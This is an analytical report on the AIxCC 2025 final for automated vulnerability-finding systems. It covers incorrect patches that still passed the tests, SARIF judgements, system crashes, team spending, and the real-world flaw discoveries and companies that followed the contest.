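### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Even a system with working validation will submit some bad patches, because a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues had two patching agents repair the planted flaws and reviewed the results by hand. The agents were MultiRetrieval, from Team Atlanta's system, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

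| Agent | Passed automatic tests | Correct on review | Share of passing patches that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | 57 of 63 | 31 | 46% |
| Claude Code | 53 of 63 | 33 | 38% |

One wrong patch for libavif, an image library, stopped the crash but gave pictures the wrong colours at their edges, because the colour conversion depends on neighbouring pixels and the patch mishandled them. Other patches limited how often a loop could run instead of fixing the error that made it endless. One patch for systemd removed a call that frees memory, which created a leak.

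More proofs and more fuzzing help catch patches that fix only part of a flaw. They would not have caught the libavif patch, because the patched program no longer crashed. Artiphishell's five minutes of fuzzing has the same limitation, which is another reason to be cautious about its perfect record.

The competing systems repaired 16 flaws that neither agent could, while the two agents between them repaired nine that none of the systems did. Since most of the systems had comparable patching agents, Zhang and colleagues blame these nine misses mainly on missing proofs, too many crashes to handle at once and unstable systems.

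Coding agents have improved since then. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeats the test with ten combinations of agent and model, using versions available that February. Each agent received the code, a crashing input and the crash log, and had three attempts. The best combinations repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws, more than the 43 that all seven systems together patched in the final. Their task was easier because they did not need to find the flaws or share resources between dozens of tasks. Still, they ran with default settings and no special instructions, so much of the complex patching software from 2025 may no longer be necessary.

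About 20% of the passing patches from the best combinations of model and agent software were wrong. The reviewers found 145 such patches across all ten combinations. The most common problem was a change to the program's normal behaviour, which occurred in 55 patches, while 38 patches treated the symptom but not the cause. The model made more difference than the agent software, although Team Atlanta ran each combination only once, so small differences may be chance.

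Team Atlanta also had an LLM choose between patches from several agents, which generally matched or beat the best single agent. Three candidates were usually enough. Artiphishell had also chosen between candidates, but it counted how many proofs of vulnerability each patch stopped, and that count cannot show whether a patch has changed what the program does.

### Bundles and SARIF reports

Most bundles were easy to get right, because a system that writes a patch from a proof already has the link between the two. Across all seven teams, 91 of 99 bundles were correct. Seven of the eight wrong ones failed because the patch did not work, and one because it linked the wrong items. Fuzzing Brain submitted five of the eight. Its Java bundles scored a net −1.1 points, so its bad patches lowered its score here as well as through the accuracy penalty.

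42-b3yond-6ug had the best record on SARIF reports, judging 10 of the 13 correctly, and Shellphish got 9. These results are modest, since calling every report true would have got 8 right. Both teams relied mainly on an LLM to judge the reports, though BugBuster also checked whether it had already found the reported flaw. BugBuster did not try to link SARIF reports into its bundles, so it missed the bonus for doing so.

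Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits accepted a report only if it matched a proof. They could never reject one, because a missing proof might only mean that the system had not found the right input yet. Five of the reports were false, so each team could give at most eight correct answers. Team Atlanta also wrongly matched proofs to two of the false reports.

FuzzingBrain also looked for a matching proof, but if it found none, it could accept a report based on its LLMs' judgement. Sheng and colleagues describe a majority vote between three models that could accept or reject a report, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the submitted code only sent verdicts of true. It sent seven verdicts, all correct. Lacrosse was designed to send both verdicts but had no counted SARIF submissions.

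## Running unattended: breakdowns, spending and later use

The systems had to run for almost six days without help from their teams. The organisers released the tasks in seven phases, each with several tasks at once, and new tasks arrived while a system was still working on earlier ones. The design requirements in Team Atlanta's paper *ATLANTIS* (2025) therefore include handling overlapping batches of tasks and limiting the damage when a single task fails.

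Wireshark put the heaviest load on the systems. Zhang and colleagues report that its 47 built harnesses take about 20.9 GB each, or about 1 TB in total, which could exhaust a machine's disk or memory. Building the project once could take over eight minutes. Team Atlanta's system allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and on one Wireshark flaw the build took most of that time. One of the team's patching agents repaired the same flaw under laboratory conditions.

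Smaller irregularities also caused failures. PDFBox, for example, came with its own copy of Jazzer, the standard Java fuzzer, which replaced the copy a system had already installed.

Stopping early reduced a team's chance to score because Wireshark, shadowsocks and systemd all came in the third phase or later. These three projects contained 21 of the 63 planted flaws, and plain fuzzing could find most of them. Two prize winners stopped partway through. The organisers' logs show no activity from Trail of Bits after the third phase or from Theori after the fourth, but both had already earned enough points to finish second and third.

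### Lacrosse

Lacrosse had the most complete breakdown of the four. Its central scheduler ran out of memory and did not recover, and because every worker depended on it, the rest of the system stopped too.

According to lkmidas's summary of the teams' podcast interviews, Lacrosse switched to another LLM if one failed or reached its rate limit. But nothing took over when the scheduler failed.

The system produced more than 1,200 proofs of one flaw, which may have helped to fill the memory by creating unnecessary jobs for the scheduler to track. This is a guess, and the ordinary load of the final may have been enough to fill it.

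### FuzzingBrain

According to Sheng and colleagues, FuzzingBrain performed very well for three days but submitted nothing after the fourth, a gap of roughly two days before the contest ended. The team suspects a crash or a critical bug but does not know the cause. The system produced gigabytes of logs within hours and kept most of them on temporary cloud machines. Those logs were lost when the cloud service recycled the machines after the contest.

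FuzzingBrain spent $63,200 of its $85,000 computing budget and $12,200 of its $50,000 LLM budget, so it never reached the limits beyond which submissions would not count.

A fault in the submission service is a more likely cause. FuzzingBrain ran only one copy of the service, and every proof and patch had to pass through it. In one practice round it froze after a few hours because of a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other indefinitely. The team fixed that deadlock, but another fault in the service could have stopped all submissions while the workers kept running.

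Zhang and colleagues describe system-wide failures at Trail of Bits, Theori and Lacrosse but not at Fuzzing Brain, although three members of Fuzzing Brain co-wrote the study. This may be because the researchers identified the Trail of Bits and Theori failures by seeing that their logs had stopped. That check would have missed Fuzzing Brain's failure if the team's system was still sending logs to the organisers.

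Fuzzing Brain might have won a prize if it had not gone silent. It earned 153.7 points in about four days, or roughly 38 a day. Two more days at that rate would have brought its total to about 229, enough for second place. But it might have scored more slowly later on, even with so many easy C flaws available, because it was stronger in Java than in C and nearly all the Java flaws came in the first two phases.

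#### Code written by LLMs

Fuzzing Brain's system has about 50,000 lines of Go and 50,000 lines of Python. The team used Cursor, an AI coding tool, to generate nearly all of it. Zhang and colleagues credit the approach with helping one of the smallest teams build an effective system with few resources. Sheng and colleagues say it made debugging much harder, because the team was less familiar with code it had not written.

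The practice rounds exposed several faults besides the deadlock. In one round, search strategies running in parallel all saved their inputs under the same file name. A failed input could overwrite a successful one before the system submitted it, so the system sent many false proofs. The team fixed this by giving each process its own file path. In another round, a critical service failed because the team had not updated its access keys, which were spread over four files.

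It is hard to say how much LLM-written code contributed to these failures. People also write deadlocks and file conflicts into parallel programs, and the missing keys were a manual error. The team had no hand-written version of the system for comparison. Its experience is stronger evidence that LLM-written code is hard to debug than that it contains more faults.

### Artiphishell

Shellphish's August 2025 post-mortem of its system, Artiphishell, describes several faults. Zhang and colleagues name only one of them, an incorrect LLM budget. They conclude that reliability problems limited how much the system's broad range of techniques added to its score.

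The spending figures are consistent with a budget that was set too low. Artiphishell spent $2,900 on LLMs, 6% of its allowance, although lkmidas describes its grammar-writing component, Grammar Guy, as using a huge amount of LLM budget. UC Santa Barbara's *Open AI 10 Billion Tokens* also describes massive use of OpenAI's models during development, but Artiphishell spent only about $400 on them in the final. The two amounts are not directly comparable, because development involves many repeated runs. If a low limit did restrict the LLMs, it could have affected the agents that write proofs and patches as well as Grammar Guy.

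Team Atlanta's system had a similarly broad design and kept scoring through all seven phases. lkmidas notes that it ran three separate subsystems, one for C, one for Java and one for both, so that the others could continue if one failed. The system was still unavailable on all the tasks for Apache POI, a Java library for office documents.

### BugBuster

42-b3yond-6ug had built BugBuster from simple, familiar parts because it feared a breakdown in the final. The practice rounds still exposed many problems, including the overloaded seed storage and the failed program slicing. The team also had to deal with these:

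- **Too many crashes to check.** In the first round, the fuzzers produced crashes faster than the system could rerun and group them. The team had to speed up this component considerably.
- **LLM rate limits.** In the second round, the seed generator and patching agent sent too many requests. The team divided its LLM use between components more carefully and limited how many copies ran at once.
- **A fixed number of machines.** BugBuster could not adjust its size to the workload, so the team had to learn how to add and remove cloud machines automatically.
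- **Overloaded message queues.** RabbitMQ, the software that passed jobs between components, crashed under heavy use. The team considered replacing it but kept it, and changed the components to handle its errors better.

The team also typically needed a day or two to repair its system whenever the organisers changed the rules, the interfaces or the standard build images.

To test BugBuster, the team collected over 200 known bugs from more than 80 open-source projects. Only about 80 bugs in 40 projects were usable. Some projects did not build with the contest's modified images, and others were labelled as C but written in C++.

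lkmidas, the main tester, usually restarted the tests whenever a colleague added a feature, so BugBuster rarely ran for long without interruption. Each component also had its own authors, and lkmidas often could not tell whether another person's component was working properly. A wrong setting that only made a component perform worse could go unnoticed for a long time. lkmidas envied Trail of Bits, which ran a complete test after every change to its code. Even that was no guarantee, since Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* reports that its system "crashed hard" in the second practice round after performing best in the first.

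BugBuster seems to have kept running in the final. It submitted a verdict on all 13 SARIF reports, and only Team Atlanta's system had more correct proofs. The emphasis on stability therefore seems to have prevented the general breakdown the team feared, though it did not prevent the patch submission bug.

### Spending

The table uses Zhang and colleagues' figures, with Team Atlanta for comparison.

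| Team | Computing | LLM use | Total | Points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 | 3.80 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $63,200 | $12,200 | $75,400 | 2.04 |
| Shellphish | $54,900 | $2,900 | $57,800 | 2.35 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 | 2.64 |
| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $600 | $7,800 | 1.25 |

Trail of Bits (2025) published a similar table that gives Lacrosse a total of $7,200, or $751 per point. The separate amounts in that table add up to about $7,700, which would make the cost about $806 per point.

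No team used up its computing or LLM budget. The four teams together spent $16,800 on LLMs, much less than Team Atlanta spent alone. Computing made up over 90% of costs for Shellphish, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse, and 84% for Fuzzing Brain, even though Fuzzing Brain's system relied mainly on LLMs to find flaws.

All four teams earned fewer points per $1,000 than any prize winner. Theori had the highest ratio, 6.63, but breakdowns also affected these ratios. BugBuster's budget paid for finding flaws and writing patches, but the submission bug kept it from scoring most of the resulting points. If it had reached the hypothetical 197 points without that bug, its ratio would have been about 4.9, higher than Team Atlanta's.

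#### Did spending more on LLMs raise the score?

The seven teams rank almost the same by LLM spending as by score. Only Theori and Fuzzing Brain swap places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect match).

Spending more on LLMs may not have caused the higher scores. A system that stops early, as Lacrosse did, loses points and stops spending on LLMs. A wrongly set budget, like Shellphish's, can reduce both spending and performance. Success can also increase spending. Most patching starts from proof that a flaw exists, so a system that finds more flaws makes more LLM requests to repair them.

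42-b3yond-6ug is the clearest reason to doubt the correlation between spending and results. The team spent little on LLMs by design, and if it had finished higher without the submission bug, the correlation would have been weaker. With only seven teams, one such change makes a large difference.

LLM spending may still have helped. FuzzingBrain's LLM strategies found nearly all of its practice-round flaws, so a much smaller budget would probably have lowered its score. But the totals cannot show how much an extra $1,000 would have raised any team's score.

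### Which real-world finds counted as security flaws

Fuzzing Brain says it found six of the flaws that the organisers had not planted. Kudu Dynamics, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund and the security company Ada Logics reported the flaws privately to the projects and withheld the details until the projects released fixes or a standard 90-day period ended.

Ada Logics checked the candidates before contacting maintainers, to avoid adding to the many poor reports that open-source projects receive. But reproducing a crash did not settle whether it was a security flaw. Woeste gives three reasons why some findings did not lead to a new security report:

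- The behaviour fell outside the threats that the project tries to protect against, as with the exceptions in Apache POI.
- The project had already changed the code between the contest and the check.
- In one case, OSS-Fuzz had already found the bug and the project had not yet fixed it.

Some projects had probably fixed bugs before the checks were finished, because they had already received the contest's fuzzing harnesses, which found the same bugs again. These cases do not count against the systems, since the bugs were real. Findings outside a project's threat model better show what the systems lacked, and Woeste suggests that future systems check a project's documentation before reporting anything. Woeste does not say how many of the 27 reproduced issues the maintainers accepted as security flaws, so the contest's count of real-world discoveries is best read as a count of reproducible bugs.

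### Discoveries and companies since the contest

All seven teams agreed to release their systems as open source, and the official AIxCC archive collects them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts FuzzingBrain. The project reports finding 62 new vulnerabilities in 26 open-source projects, including the printing system CUPS and the reverse-engineering tool Ghidra. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of them and patched 36.

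A newer FuzzingBrain update adds 41 findings and 24 projects, most of them components of the Chromium browser or widely used security-critical libraries. It rates about half of the findings as high severity and none as critical. Memory errors are the most common type.

*FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a version of the system that has changed considerably since the final. Several LLM agents now examine suspicious points in the code and test them using feedback from running the program. This version detected 36 of 40 vulnerabilities in a benchmark based on the final. The paper also reports 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 projects, of which 26 were confirmed and 23 fixed. These may overlap with the project's other counts, so adding the totals could count some vulnerabilities twice.

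42-b3yond-6ug has found 12 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and related components, according to Woeste, and 10 in other software such as the directory server OpenLDAP. The final did not include the kernel, but in the semifinal 42-b3yond-6ug was the only team to find a flaw in the kernel challenge.

The confirmed discoveries are good evidence that the current systems can find flaws that maintainers consider real. This matters because a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. But the discoveries are weak evidence of how well the 2025 versions worked. The teams have since improved their systems, newer LLMs are much more capable, and people can now choose the targets, restart a failed run and check the results before reporting them. The counts also don't include the cost of the searches or the number of false reports the teams discarded. Maintainers had not confirmed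 19 of FuzzingBrain's first 62 findings, and may have rejected them or not yet replied.

Members of Shellphish have founded a company, also called Artiphishell, to sell a product based on their work. Arizona State University's *From hackademic to funded founder* reports that the company has raised about $1.5 million, with Wil Gibbs, a co-leader of the team, as chief executive. The product examines warnings from the scanners that companies already use, instead of searching for new bugs. It checks whether an attacker could reach the flagged code, tries to reproduce the flaw and, if it succeeds, writes a patch.

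This kind of filtering is clearly needed. In *AIxCC curl details*, Stenberg says the security company ZeroPath had recently sent curl over 600 potential issues, not all of them correct. Gibbs says that in one test of 1,000 warnings, Artiphishell's product reproduced about 50 as real vulnerabilities. That could save developers a great deal of work. The product gives the rest a lower priority because it could not reproduce them, but some may be real flaws for which it failed to find the right input.

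Lacrosse has a much smaller public record since the final. Two of its members, Michael Pelican and David Musliner, co-wrote Zhang and colleagues' study, but Woeste's account of later discoveries includes none by the team.
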